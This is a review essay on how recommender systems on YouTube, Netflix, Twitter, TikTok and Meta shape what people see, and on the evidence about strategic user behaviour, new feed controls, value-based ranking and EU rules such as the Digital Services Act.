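On YouTube, the dispute has mostly been about whether recommendations lead people to extreme political videos. Viewing records can't settle it, because they don't show what the same people would have watched without the recommender. Nor can bots that click on recommendations, because there is no real viewer to compare them with. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) combined viewing records with bots.

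The researchers picked 125 viewing histories, each of 120 videos, from the desktop browsing records of 87,988 Americans between October 2021 and December 2022. Of these, 32 were centrist and 93 contained a substantial amount of far-right material. Histories like those 93 make up only about 1% of the total, so the researchers deliberately included far more of them than a random sample would.

For each history, four bots watched the first 60 videos, which gave YouTube the same evidence about all four. Then they parted ways. One bot went on to watch the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three let YouTube choose: one always took the top recommendation beside the current video, one took a random recommendation from that sidebar, and one took a random recommendation from the homepage. The researchers gave each video a score for political leaning, based on its channel, and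 calculated:

preference = partisanship of the real person's videos − partisanship of the recommended videos

The difference was small for centrist viewers but large and positive for heavy viewers of far-right channels, meaning that the real people watched more partisan videos than the bots that followed recommendations. Each additional far-right video among the first 60 increased the difference by 0.002 to 0.003. Thirty such videos would increase it by 0.06 to 0.09, or about one standard deviation of the scores. A separate run with viewers of far-left channels gave similar results.

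The team also had bots copy a far-right viewer for either 30 or 120 videos and then switch to copying a centrist one. After about 30 centrist videos, far-right recommendations had almost disappeared from the sidebar, however long the earlier history was. The homepage changed more slowly, especially after the longer history, and still contained a few far-right recommendations after 90 centrist videos.

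These results are evidence against the idea that YouTube was steadily pulling its viewers towards the far right in 2023. People who watched a lot of far-right material watched more of it than they would have by following the recommendations. But YouTube's own decisions had shaped the default recommendations the bots received. The company changed its recommender in 2019 and said that this cut the watch time of "borderline content and harmful misinformation" by 50 to 70%. For this reason, Hosseinmardi and colleagues limit their conclusions to the period since then. They also compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and their records did not cover phones.

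In the formula, "preference" means whatever is left after subtracting the recommended path. If a YouTube sidebar holds 30 videos, one of them far-right, and a viewer clicks on that one, a bot choosing at random would have picked it one time in thirty. The formula would therefore attribute nearly all of the click to the viewer's preference, even though YouTube supplied the video and the viewer might never have come across it otherwise. The experiment measures what happens when someone stops choosing among recommendations, so it doesn't show what would happen if there were none.

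The study also does not examine how the viewers acquired their tastes. Each bot started with 60 videos from a viewer's history, and the comparison began after that. The viewer might have found far-right channels through friends, another website or YouTube's own earlier recommendations, and the result would be the same. The paper acknowledges a feedback loop between preferences and platform design, but its experiment takes the preferences as given.

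### The same people with a different recommender

Netflix can change the recommender itself, which outside researchers cannot do. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment on 8.56 million subscribers that ran for 60 days from February to April 2025. All six authors worked for Netflix. The company randomly assigned subscribers either to a version of the recommender frozen at the start of the experiment or to the live version, which engineers kept updating. The updates included new model designs and new weights for actions such as plays, viewing time and thumbs-up ratings. With groups this large, random assignment makes their tastes and histories practically identical on average, so any difference in what they watched must come from the updates.

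The paper divides titles by how often people played them: the top 5% ("superstars"), the bottom half ("long tail") and everything in between ("middle tail"). The updated recommender showed fewer superstars and more of the middle tail, and viewing shifted in the same direction. The long tail hardly changed.

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index measures concentration by adding up the squared shares of all titles. It would be 0.5 if two titles each had half of all plays, and 0.1 if ten titles each had a tenth. The updates lowered the index by 5.7% for recommendations but only 1.2% for plays, as one would expect if people don't accept every suggestion. Total viewing hours rose by 0.37%, and the number of different titles each person played rose by 1.2%.

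The paper's explanation is that a recommender falls back on hits when it has little evidence that someone would prefer something else. A better model needs less evidence, so it can find the people who would enjoy a moderately popular series, but there is still too little data on the least popular titles. If this is right, the new recommender inferred more from the same histories. It is less clear that the typical choice improved. Subscribers gave 0.57% more thumbs-up ratings in total, but they gave one to a slightly smaller share of their titles, perhaps because they were trying things they would otherwise have passed over.

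These effects are small, but they come from two months of routine updates to a mature system, not from switching recommendations on or off. Aridor and colleagues cite an earlier estimate, from a Netflix model, that returning to the main algorithm of ten years ago would reduce the number of days on which people watch something by 4%. The two months of updates raised that number by 0.21%, about a twentieth as much. According to the paper, none of the updates aimed to promote moderately popular titles, so neither the subscribers nor the engineers set out to move viewing away from the hits.

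*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin et al., 2025) compared the algorithmic and chronological Twitter feeds of the same people at the same time in February 2023. Its main analysis matched 188 right-leaning users with 188 left-leaning users of similar background. Posts by Elon Musk, who had recently bought the company, appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of these 376 people and in the algorithmic feeds of 179. The New York Times, the Associated Press and CNN were among the ten most widely seen accounts in the chronological feeds, but not in the algorithmic ones.

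Right-leaning accounts as a group gained visibility in the algorithmic feed for Democrats, Republicans and independents alike. The advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for how agitating an account's posts were, whether it was verified and whether Musk had replied to it or shared its posts, so they doubt that the system favoured the right as such. The data cover about two weeks on a platform that has since changed considerably. Even so, each person had two quite different feeds with the same history.

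### Predicting is not deciding

In a summary of the YouTube study on the researchers' lab website, Gardiner concludes that "the user's agency ultimately influences what content they engage with". The reasoning behind such statements is roughly that the user controls the feed because it follows from a history the user made.

What users do influences their feeds, but that doesn't mean they control them. On YouTube, a viewer who switched to centrist videos had a very different sidebar 30 videos later. A credit score also follows from a person's history of borrowing and repaying, yet borrowers don't control their scores. The lender or scoring company picks the formula, and borrowers may not know which payments count or by how much. An outsider who knew the formula and someone's record could predict the score perfectly. That would show that the formula is consistent, but it wouldn't show who decided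 what the formula should reward. On Netflix, people's viewing changed when the formula changed, even though their histories stayed the same on average.

To control a feed, a person must also be able to change it by doing something they could reasonably think of. The TikTok accounts that signalled interest in climate videos did so by searching for them, watching them to the end, liking them and bookmarking them, which is about as clear a signal as a user can give without a dedicated setting. Together, these accounts got six climate videos in 15 days.

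Even if half of a new user's TikTok feed has no visible connection with their record, they don't necessarily lack control, because they may have opened the app hoping for something unfamiliar. How well a user's history predicts their feed is a different quantity from how much control they have over it, and either can be high while the other is low.

The weaker premise is that users make their own histories. According to Aridor and colleagues, about 80% of viewing on Netflix starts from a recommendation, so a subscriber's history is largely a list of suggestions they accepted. They could have refused these suggestions, but they were choosing from what Netflix showed them.

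*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* describes vaccination accounts that were instructed to watch both suitable vaccination videos and cooking videos, and that had only ever searched for vaccination. TikTok offered them few vaccination videos and more and more cooking videos, which they watched. By the end, cooking made up more than half of what they were shown. Anyone reading their histories would have taken them for cooking enthusiasts who had lost interest in vaccines, although their instructions had never changed.

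## Can users steer a feed by acting differently?

The test accounts described so far followed fixed rules, but people can change their behaviour when they dislike where a feed is going. Someone might scroll past a cat video they would enjoy because watching it could fill the feed with cats, or let a dull video by a favourite creator play to the end, hoping to see more of that creator's work.

In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) define such strategic use by contrast with naive use. A naive user responds to each item in whatever way is most enjoyable at that moment, so their behaviour depends only on the item. A strategic user aims for the most enjoyment over a whole series of recommendations, including those that their current response will affect. Their behaviour therefore also depends on how they think the system works and whether they expect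 further recommendations, both of which an experimenter can vary.

### The music-player experiment

Cen and colleagues built a music player and recruited 750 people online. They excluded some for technical problems, inattention or extreme values, which left 657. Each person had two five-minute listening sessions. The player chose the songs at random, so people's behaviour did not affect what they heard, and only the instructions differed.

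At the start, the researchers told half the participants that the system would learn their tastes and recommend songs to them at the end. They told the other half that the study was about the tastes of the general population. Before the second session, they told one group that likes and dislikes would now count more, and another that listening time would. They told a third group only to use the player as they would use Spotify or Pandora.

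The group that heard about likes gave an average of 11.7 likes and dislikes per person, compared with 6.4 in the group that heard about listening time. The third group was roughly halfway between. Expecting recommendations led people to give 3.6 more likes and dislikes each, skip three more songs within the first five seconds, and spend less time on each song. They seem to have given up some listening pleasure to provide more feedback.

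Participants might have done what they thought the researchers wanted. But the message about listening time reduced likes and dislikes without mentioning them, and people who expected recommendations also made more use of controls that no message had mentioned. However, if people responded to the messages to get better songs, those who expected recommendations should have responded most, and the experiment found no clear sign of this. So some of the response may have been habit or helpfulness. The study also did not measure whether strategic behaviour gets people better recommendations.

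In a survey afterwards, about 47% of participants described strategic use in their daily lives, 28% did not, and the other answers were unclear. These figures are rough because ChatGPT classified the answers in ten runs, and the results varied widely between runs. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports a survey of 100 people, in which 68 said they had interacted with something to change their own recommendations and 62 said they had avoided something for the same reason.

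The methods vary widely. One of the music-player participants gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, because they love punk and wanted more of it. Another clicks "like" on YouTube videos they don't enjoy and "dislike" on ones they do, to stay unpredictable, and finds what they want through their subscriptions. Others open links in a private window or keep several accounts.

### Folk theories

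Acting strategically requires some idea of how the system works. Researchers call users' own explanations of the system folk theories, and Kaplan and colleagues note that people form them partly from one another. *Middle-Aged Video Consumers' Beliefs About Algorithmic Recommendations on YouTube* (2020) compares its findings with theories that earlier researchers recorded among Facebook users. One is the "Global Popularity Theory", that a post's likes and comments largely determine whether it appears in people's feeds. Another is the "Eye of Providence" theory, that Facebook sees everything its users do. The YouTube users named similar influences on their recommendations, including their own watch history, other people's viewing and data from third parties.

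Interviews record what people believe, but checking whether those beliefs are true requires company documents or audits. Some are roughly right. YouTube's homepage relies on watch history, and Facebook uses a post's total likes and comments, though only as two inputs among many.

People seem less sure how much each signal counts. In the music experiment, those who expected recommendations gave more likes but did not vary their listening time more from song to song, which suggests they thought likes mattered most. But watching may matter more on TikTok, as the 2025 audit suggested, so someone who withholds likes from a kind of video but keeps watching it may change their feed very little.

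A folk theory can also fit one person's experience and still be wrong in general. Kaplan and colleagues cite interview studies in which TikTok users said that "Not interested" does not stop unwanted videos. The button usually worked for test accounts that pressed it every time, but a person who tried it three times and saw no change would reasonably conclude that it does nothing.

Some TikTok users also believe that the platform suppresses posts by marginalised groups. Fedorova and colleagues cite a 2020 report in the Intercept that TikTok had told moderators to suppress posts by "the ugly and poor". The report makes the suspicion understandable, but an instruction to moderators is not evidence of what the recommender does.

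### How far ahead a user has to plan

Even a user who understands the system may find it hard to act on that knowledge. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user whose impulses and considered aims differ. The considered side decides whether to open an item, and the impulsive side decides how long to stay. The platform tries to maximise engagement. It can recommend tempting items, which hold everyone longer, or items that this user values more. Some other users value the tempting items more.

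Suppose a tempting item holds the user for 20 minutes and a better one for 10. If the user opens everything, the platform gets more of their time by recommending tempting items. To change that, the user must open tempting items less than half the time, so that they bring in under 10 minutes on average. This may not work when enough other users prefer tempting items, because the platform will start each session with one whatever this user does. The user then has to refuse it outright to show that they are different.

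Refusing has a price, because the tempting item is still worth something. Say it is worth 8 to the user and the better item is worth 10. Accepting brings 8 now and 8 from every later recommendation. Refusing brings nothing now and 10 from every later one. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the user's horizon, which is roughly the number of recommendations, including the present one, that they take into account. Refusing pays only if

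horizon > value of better item ÷ (value of better item − value of tempting item)

In this case the horizon must exceed 10 ÷ 2, or five recommendations. If the tempting item were worth 9, the horizon would have to exceed ten. A user therefore has to plan furthest ahead when the tempting item is nearly as good as the better one. Users with a shorter horizon open every tempting item, and the platform keeps recommending such items.

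Shirali then adds a button that takes a little effort to press and only signals disinterest. The user can now press it and still open tempting items almost half the time. If pressing it lowers the user's payoff by 1, the first recommendation brings the user about 3 (half of 8, minus 1) instead of nothing, and the horizon needed falls from 5 to 3.5. The button helps because the user can signal disinterest without giving up the item entirely.

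Steering a real feed probably takes more effort than it does in the model. In the model, the platform already knows how each type of user behaves, so a single refusal can be enough. The platform also learns only from whether people open an item. TikTok plays videos automatically and uses watching time as a signal, so its recommender also learns from what people watch on impulse. Skipped topics often return once the user watches them again, so users may have to keep up the effort.

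### Clicking less to protect an opinion

Some users may care less about getting better recommendations than about keeping their own views. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025) model this case in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*. Each time a user clicks, their new opinion is a weighted average of their original opinion, their friends' current opinions and the recommended content. If they don't click, only the first two count. A "reactive" user lowers their probability of clicking whenever their opinion has drifted beyond a set tolerance.

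Suppose the weights are 50% for the original opinion, 20% for friends and 30% for the content. Everyone starts with the same opinion, and the platform keeps recommending a different one. A user who always clicks ends up 37.5% of the way towards the recommended opinion. One who stops clicking still ends up about 11% of the way there, because their friends keep clicking and pass on some of the influence. Without friends, that user would return to their original opinion.

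The paper proves that if the recommendations are strong enough to push an always-clicking user past the tolerance, the reactive user's probability of clicking falls to zero. This result is partly built in, since the rule lets the probability fall but never rise. The user is better off only if they care enough about keeping their opinion relative to enjoying the content. They must also notice the drift, which may be difficult when it is gradual. In the mathematical analysis, the platform recommends the same thing whatever the user does, so the user withdraws from the feed rather than steering it.

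### Acting as a group

A recommender learns from everyone's behaviour, so a group can change what other people see. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024) simulated fans who promote a new song by each adding it to a playlist. They took a public version of the model that the streaming service Deezer uses to extend playlists and trained it on a large set of Spotify playlists.

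Such a model learns which songs tend to follow which, and recommends only the best few matches. A song scattered across many contexts may never be among them, so the fans coordinated where they put it. They inserted it either just before a song that was popular in the group's playlists, so that many playlists supported the same association, or just after a rare song, where there was little competing evidence. With good placement, a song promoted by a group controlling less than 0.01% of the training data got up to 40 times as many recommendations as an average song that appeared equally often. Putting the song at the same position in every playlist was largely ineffective.

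Fedorova and colleagues analyse a campaign in which mainstream users deliberately engage with niche work so that the platform will recommend it to people who would like it. In their model, the platform can't fully learn everyone's tastes. It keeps only the strongest patterns found in a table of ratings, which stand for engagement of any kind.

For example, suppose 100 popular books have 20 fans each, who rate their book 5 and have no interest in any other. A niche book has four such fans. A pattern's strength is the square root of the sum of its squared ratings, which is 22.4 for each popular book and 10 for the niche one. If the platform discards patterns weaker than 15, it recommends popular books to the niche fans, who don't want them. But if one fan of each popular book also rates the niche book 2, the weakest pattern in the table has a strength of 20, so the platform keeps every pattern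 and recommends everyone their favourite.

The paper proves that such a campaign helps the niche fans and makes nobody's recommendations worse, under certain conditions:

- Mainstream and minority users have no tastes in common, and the niche fans like only the one item.
- The campaign is large enough, and its ratings high enough, to lift the item above the platform's cut-off.
- The campaigners rate the item lower than any mainstream user rates their favourite. Otherwise the platform could mistake campaigners for real fans.

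Fans of other niche items still get recommendations they don't want. The group also needs a reasonably accurate estimate of the platform's cut-off and of other people's tastes. An appendix gives similar results for groups whose tastes overlap.

The researchers also ran a simulation with data from the book site Goodreads, which did not meet all these conditions. They altered the records of 80% of the users who favoured popular young-adult books, so that each appeared to have engaged with little-known authors. With the original records, the recommender picked books by ten such authors for between 7% and 58% of the test users who liked them. With the altered records, it did so for at least 90%, and its overall accuracy hardly changed. However, each author had only 10 to 26 such test users, and a real campaign would be unlikely to enlist 80% of mainstream readers.

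There is much less evidence from real platforms. Fedorova and colleagues cite reports that TikTok users organised to boost Black creators in 2020, and that others did the same for books by marginalised authors. These reports show that people coordinate, but not that recommendations changed as a result, and the researchers know of no large behavioural experiment on the question. In their survey, 32 of the 100 people had tried to influence other people's feeds. One had liked, shared, saved and commented on a stranger's fundraising video so that more people would see it.

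Fake accounts can also promote an item this way, which is known as a shilling attack. A platform that guards against these attacks might block real fans too.

### When a like is an instruction

Strategic use makes behaviour harder to interpret. In the music experiment, the songs were random and the groups comparable, yet one group used the like and dislike buttons nearly twice as much as another. Anyone who saw only the logs might conclude that this group had stronger feelings about music. Cen and colleagues describe how this could mislead a company testing a new recommender. Likes might rise because the recommendations had become worse and users were trying harder to correct them.

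The group campaigns also distort the record. In the niche book example, 100 people appear to have some interest in a book they don't care about. Fedorova and colleagues point out that if the platform measures its success by total engagement, their protest also counts as an improvement.

Strategic signals are not always misleading. The listener who gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated misrepresented their opinion of the song but gave the system accurate information about their taste in punk. The system would have logged the same thumbs-up from someone who loved the song.

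## Do newer controls and legal rights give users more say?

Buttons such as "Not interested" usually don't show what the user objected to, so the platform has to infer it. Since December 2025, Meta has added controls to Instagram, Threads and Facebook that let people describe what they want in words. Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, explained why in a post reproduced in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm*. He wrote that the main feed on every major app now consists mostly of accounts that users never chose to follow, and that people's sense of agency shrinks as software gets better at predicting what they want. He also thinks that this kind of feed has worked and that the apps would matter much less without it, so the new controls adjust the recommender rather than replace it.

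### What the new controls promise

Instagram's "Your Algorithm" control opens with an AI-written summary of the topics that shape the user's recommendations, according to the company's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025). Users can ask for more or less of a topic or type in new ones. The control first covered Reels, Instagram's short videos, then expanded to the Explore page in April 2026 and the main feed in June. A change made in one place now applies in all three. Some recommended posts carry a label, such as "From Running", that shows the interest behind them.

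Meta also added a "Your Algorithm" control to Facebook in October 2026. *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations* (Sunil, 2026) reports that people can describe in their own words what they want to see, and that Facebook may ask follow-up questions. Meta says recommendations adapt "within the same session".

On Threads, Meta's text-based app, users can ask to see more or less of a topic by writing a public post that begins "Dear Algo". The request changes their feed for three days, according to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026), and other people can repost it to apply it to their own feeds. Three days is about right for someone avoiding spoilers for a television series, but someone who never wants to see dieting tips would have to publicly repeat the request about ten times a month.

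TikTok's "Manage Topics" setting lets people ask for more or less of a broad subject, and a separate setting lets them filter by keyword. The recommender researcher Christoph Trattner (2026) points out in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* that, according to TikTok, the topic controls do not remove a subject entirely.

Some of the simpler controls are designed to have more definite effects. Meta's *User Control* lists an option to "snooze" suggested posts for 30 days, a hidden words list that filters out suggested posts containing those words, and a chronological feed of followed accounts. The effect of a written request to "Your Algorithm" is less certain because, as Trattner notes, Facebook combines such instructions with the signals it already has. If someone asks for fewer celebrity videos and then watches three to the end, the request and the viewing conflict, and the user cannot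 tell which will count for more.

Trattner gives the example of someone who reads about an illness for two weeks while a friend waits for test results. The results are good, but the feed keeps showing content about the illness. Instagram lets people reset their recommendations, but it then learns again from what they do next, so a reset leaves no lasting instruction to exclude one interest. Trattner argues that an explicit pause or removal should hold for its stated period unless the user changes it, while a milder "show less" could remain open to revision.

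In Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* (2025), a reporter tried the Reels control and found that recommendations adjusted surprisingly fast. However, Instagram labelled a skiing clip as snowboarding, and the reporter had no way to ask for fewer ads. This is one person's impression, and there was no second account to show what would have appeared without the control. An independent audit could test written requests on matched accounts, as researchers did with "Not interested", and follow the feeds for several weeks. Trattner suggests checking whether an excluded topic returns before the agreed date, and whether people understand what has replaced it.

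### How a written wish enters the ranking

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Shape Your Feed*, describe a Meta system that accepts taps, typed requests and conversations with the company's AI assistant. The system keeps a written profile of what each user has said they like and dislike. Once the ordinary models have scored the candidate posts, a language model compares the posts with the profile and gives each one an alignment score. The score is positive if the post fits a stated interest and negative if it fits a stated dislike. The system removes every post that scores below a threshold and orders the rest by a weighted average:

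final score = α × alignment + (1 − α) × predicted engagement

Suppose a user asks for more cooking. A cooking post has an alignment of 0.9 and a predicted engagement of 0.3, while a celebrity post has 0 and 0.8. If α, the weight on alignment, is 0.5, the cooking post ranks higher, by 0.60 to 0.40. If α is 0.2, the celebrity post ranks higher, by 0.64 to 0.42. Meta chooses α, so it can change which post ranks higher even when the user's request stays the same.

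Requests for less can be more powerful in this design, because the system removes any post below the threshold whatever its predicted engagement, while it only weighs a stated interest against predicted engagement. When a user states a new interest, the system also searches the platform for posts beyond those the ordinary system had gathered, but it picks from the results by predicted engagement. Someone who asks for history will get the history posts they are most likely to respond to, which may not be the ones they would learn most from.

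All this depends on the language model recognising which posts fit the profile. In a check against human judgments of 1,029 examples, it found about three quarters of the matches, and about a quarter of the posts it labelled as matches were not. Its overall accuracy was 95.8%, but this overstates how well it identifies matches, because most of the examples were not matches and the model was usually right about those.

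Meta's ordinary models, which learn from users' behaviour, do much worse at this task. They predict how likely a user is to press "Show less" on a post, but Xu and colleagues found that these predictions barely differed between posts that matched the user's stated preferences and posts that didn't. The 90th percentile of the predicted probability was 0.208 for posts that matched and 0.199 for those that didn't.

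### Meta's test on a live feed

Meta tried the system for several months on randomly selected adults in the United States and Canada. It tested only the tap options, to avoid mixing the effects of several new features, so the test provides little evidence about typed requests. The tap options appear on a post and offer reasons specific to it, such as a sub-topic or a style. The comparison group saw fixed options such as "spam". Another group got the new options without the rest of the system, so their answers did not change the ranking in the new way.

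| Change relative to the ordinary feed | New options only | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on the feedback options | +3.30% | +2.90% |
| Posts dismissed | +0.68% (not significant) | −1.70% |
| Posts disliked | −0.13% (not significant) | −2.74% |
| Viewing in areas of interest new to the user | −0.03% (not significant) | +0.16% |

The new options drew more clicks in both groups, but dislikes fell only in the group where the system acted on the answers. The drop can't be explained by people using the new options instead of "dislike", because dislikes would then also have fallen in the group that got the options alone. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to removing unwanted posts and re-ordering the others, although the experiment did not test the two changes separately.

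A fall of 2.74% means about 27 fewer dislikes in every thousand. The effect is small, but the average probably includes many people who never tapped an option and so kept the ordinary ranking. The effect on those who did respond may have been considerably larger. Fewer dislikes also don't necessarily mean that people were happier with their feeds. The company tested its own product on measures it chose, so this is weaker evidence than the same result from outsiders.

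### Ranking by values

Meta's system still gives weight to predicted engagement. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that orders posts entirely by the values they express. It uses 19 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. A language model rates how strongly a post expresses each value, from 0 to 6, and the user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1. Each rating is multiplied by the user's weight for that value, and the results are added to give the post's score. A post rated 6 for caring gains 6 points if the user gives caring a weight of 1, and loses 6 if the weight is −1.

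The researchers tested the method on people's own X feeds. In the first experiment, 141 people filled in a questionnaire about their values. They then saw two unlabelled feeds side by side, one in X's order and one ranked by a value they had rated highly. They correctly identified which feed contained more of that value in 76.1% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy varied by value, from about nine in ten for "caring" to no better than chance for "interpersonal conformity", which means avoiding upsetting others.

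In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders, and recognised the resulting feed in 63.4% of trials. The rate was 72.6% for those who moved a single slider and 61.5% for those who moved several. People who could use all 19 sliders mostly set them in line with their questionnaire answers, although the average correlation was only 0.39. The order of their new feeds was almost unrelated to X's order.

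These results show that people can build a feed that reflects their stated values well enough for them to notice the difference. People still recognised their own feed when the researchers repeated part of the second experiment with a shuffled feed in place of X's, so they were noticing more than a change in order. Neither experiment measured whether people preferred the new feed or would have kept using it. The method also only rearranged 200 to 270 posts that X had already selected, so there would have been few posts to promote for a value that X's system rarely favours.

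A list of 19 values may leave out the one a person cares about. In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) built a browser extension for X that offers 78 values, drawn from six earlier lists. In an experiment with 257 people, those with the full set could express what they wanted more precisely than those limited to a single list. The team had to leave out some values, such as "diversity of content", because nobody can tell from one post whether a feed is varied.

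In the second study of the Bluesky tool by Goyal and colleagues, six of ten participants wanted more variety, more balance or an occasional surprise, but none could ask for it directly. One wanted their instructions not to apply to about a tenth of the feed. A tool that scores posts one at a time cannot carry out such a request, because that would require a rule for the feed as a whole.

### Controls people forget to use

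Goyal and colleagues gave those ten people three versions of the tool. The simplest had only buttons on each post. The next added typed requests and filters for keywords and authors, and the fullest added weights, matching by meaning, and clickable topics within posts. Even with the fullest version, nine people used the buttons, while four typed a request. The six who didn't type one had already got what they wanted by other means.

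Typed requests sometimes failed because the tool took them too literally. One participant asked for academic papers, and the tool suggested filtering for the word "academic". When another participant excluded a dietary term as a keyword, their feed emptied because the rule also removed useful posts that mentioned the word. Switching the rule to match by meaning restored the feed.

More controls did not always feel like more work. Four of the ten people found a simpler version more demanding, mainly because they had to correct it when it misunderstood them. But one person said the controls got in the way of reading with the simplest version, three said so with the next, and five with the fullest. With so few people and a single session, these counts are useful mainly for deciding what to look for in a larger study.

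For a longer trial, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, built a browser extension for YouTube Shorts and tested it on 15 people over ten days. All of them could list what they wanted to see more of or avoid. Seven kept this list on a separate page, and the software acted on each new wish once, then again only if they pressed a button. For the other eight, Compass brought up these wishes while they watched, for example by asking whether a video fitted one of them or by suggesting a new one after they disliked something.

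Compass also automates the strategic behaviour that some users carry out themselves. If fewer than 6% of recent videos match a user's wish, it searches for videos that do, then plays and likes them in a background tab so that YouTube's recommender will suggest more like them. If that doesn't work, it inserts matching videos directly into the feed.

| | Compass | Separate settings page |
|---|---|---|
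| Share of videos matching what people wanted more of | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watch time spent on such videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Times each person refined a wish | 11.5 | 0.14 |

The seven people with the separate page refined a wish only once in total. They seldom pressed the button to realign their feeds, even though their feeds matched their wishes less well than the other group's did, and one forgot that the system existed. This gap between the groups narrowed over the sessions but did not close. The groups did not differ significantly on content people wanted to avoid, perhaps because both versions filtered it out.

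The groups were tiny, the researchers recruited them through personal connections, and everyone used a computer although most people watch short videos on a phone. Some of the difference also comes from videos that Compass inserted, so the 49.3% doesn't measure how well YouTube responds to its users. It is harder to dismiss the finding that only the people who got reminders revised their wishes with any regularity, although both groups had written theirs down and could change them.

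Instagram seems to have run into the same problem. *Instagram tests more algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the company was looking for ways to make "Your Algorithm" easier to find, such as letting users open it by pulling down the home screen, or placing topic controls between Reels. Mosseri warned that some of these ideas might not work.

### Feeling in control

The people who used Compass also felt more in control of their feeds than the comparison group did. On its own, that would be weak evidence that a control works, as *The Illusion of Control* (2018) showed. Vaccaro, Huang and colleagues built an experimental social media feed in which some settings worked and others changed the feed at random. People were more satisfied with the feed when it had settings, whether or not the settings worked. When the results were not what they expected, they often blamed themselves,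 even if the setting was random.

This means that a survey in which users say a new feature gives them more control cannot show that it does, because a useless feature could get the same answers. Researchers also need a comparison group with a dummy version, or a direct measurement of the feed. In the Compass trial both groups had controls, so having controls doesn't explain the difference. But Compass also displayed a notice whenever it adjusted the feed, and those notices alone may have reassured users. The share of matching videos is better evidence. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving the feeds unlabelled, so that people had to find the effect of their own settings.

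People may also doubt a working control because they can't see its effect, as with YouTube's buttons. Several people in the Compass comparison group could not tell how the system had interpreted what they wanted. Labels such as Instagram's "From Running" partly address this by explaining the posts that appear, but they can't show users what the system has left out.

### What European law requires

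Companies can withdraw a voluntary control whenever they like, but the EU's Digital Services Act makes some choice compulsory. Article 27, one of the two main provisions Trattner summarises, requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders and how users can influence them. If a platform offers several ways to order a feed, it must make the choice directly accessible to users, but the article does not require it to offer more than one.

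Article 38 requires very large platforms and search engines designated by the European Commission to offer at least one option for each recommender that does not rely on profiling. Profiling roughly means using personal data to assess someone's interests or behaviour. A feed of whatever is most popular in the country could meet the requirement. The article lets people opt out of personalisation but gives them no say in what the personalised feed maximises. Neither article creates a general right to a full reset.

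A setting also gives users less control if the platform keeps resetting it. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram kept returning people to the profiled feed after they switched away from it. In October 2025, in preliminary proceedings, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to preserve Dutch users' choice when they moved to another part of the app or reopened it. The court set a penalty of €100,000 for each day of non-compliance, up to €5 million. Meta said it would appeal.

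The Commission has gone into more detail for children. Its 2025 guidelines on protecting minors recommend complete and permanent feed resets, and feedback options with swift, direct and lasting effects. This is a much higher standard than a "Dear Algo" request, which lasts three days. The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission uses them to assess whether platforms meet their legal duty to protect minors. Trattner would like the same attention paid to lasting effects for adults. The Digital Fairness Act, a planned consumer law expected to deal with unfair personalisation, is one opportunity to do this. The Commission was still preparing it in November 2026.

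### Choice and the default

One argument for user choice is that people want different things from the same material. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite earlier research in which some people wanted to avoid misinformation altogether, while others wanted to see what their relatives were seeing so they could discuss it with them. No single default can suit both groups. Someone must also decide which values a feed promotes, and many people who distrust the platforms would not trust a government with that decision either.

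One objection to relying on user controls is that most people never change the default. Barua and colleagues cite research showing that only a small fraction of users build a custom feed on platforms that allow it. Xu and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own system, where people who give no explicit feedback mostly get the ordinary ranking. If that ranking causes harm, a better settings page will not protect them. Trattner, who argues for stronger controls, accepts that they cannot replace safe defaults.

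Low use does not prove that people are content, though. They may not know that an alternative exists, or may have chosen it and found that the app had switched them back. Others may dislike some of what a personalised feed promotes but keep it because the alternative the law provides, a feed without profiling, also removes recommendations they value. The number of people who use such a feed would therefore be a poor measure of how many want their feed optimised for a different objective.

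Asking people while they scroll, as Compass does, could reduce the gap between active and passive users. Xu and colleagues propose asking users when their interests seem to be changing. They also plan to explore using the profiles of people who state their wishes to improve the feeds of people who rarely give any signal. The passive majority might then get a feed closer to what people say they want, but it would be based on other people's stated wishes.

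## Do clicks and replies show what people want?

Recommenders learn from likes, replies and watch time on the assumption that people engage with what they want to see. In a post about its "Show more" and "Show less" buttons, Meta wrote that likes and interactions "indirectly tell us what people like to see". It also acknowledged that some people like a post and then ask to see less like it.

Some of these mismatches are deliberate, as when a listener who wants more punk gives a thumbs-up to a song they hate. But people also click on things without a plan and later wish they hadn't. If a platform treats those clicks as evidence of what people want, it will show them more of what they regret clicking on.

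### One account, two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host. A guest eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps and the host refills it, although the guest may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away. The platform in the paper's model tries to make users as happy as possible but can observe only how much they consume, so users can lose out even though it is trying to help them. In Shirali's similar model, the platform pursues engagement for its own sake.

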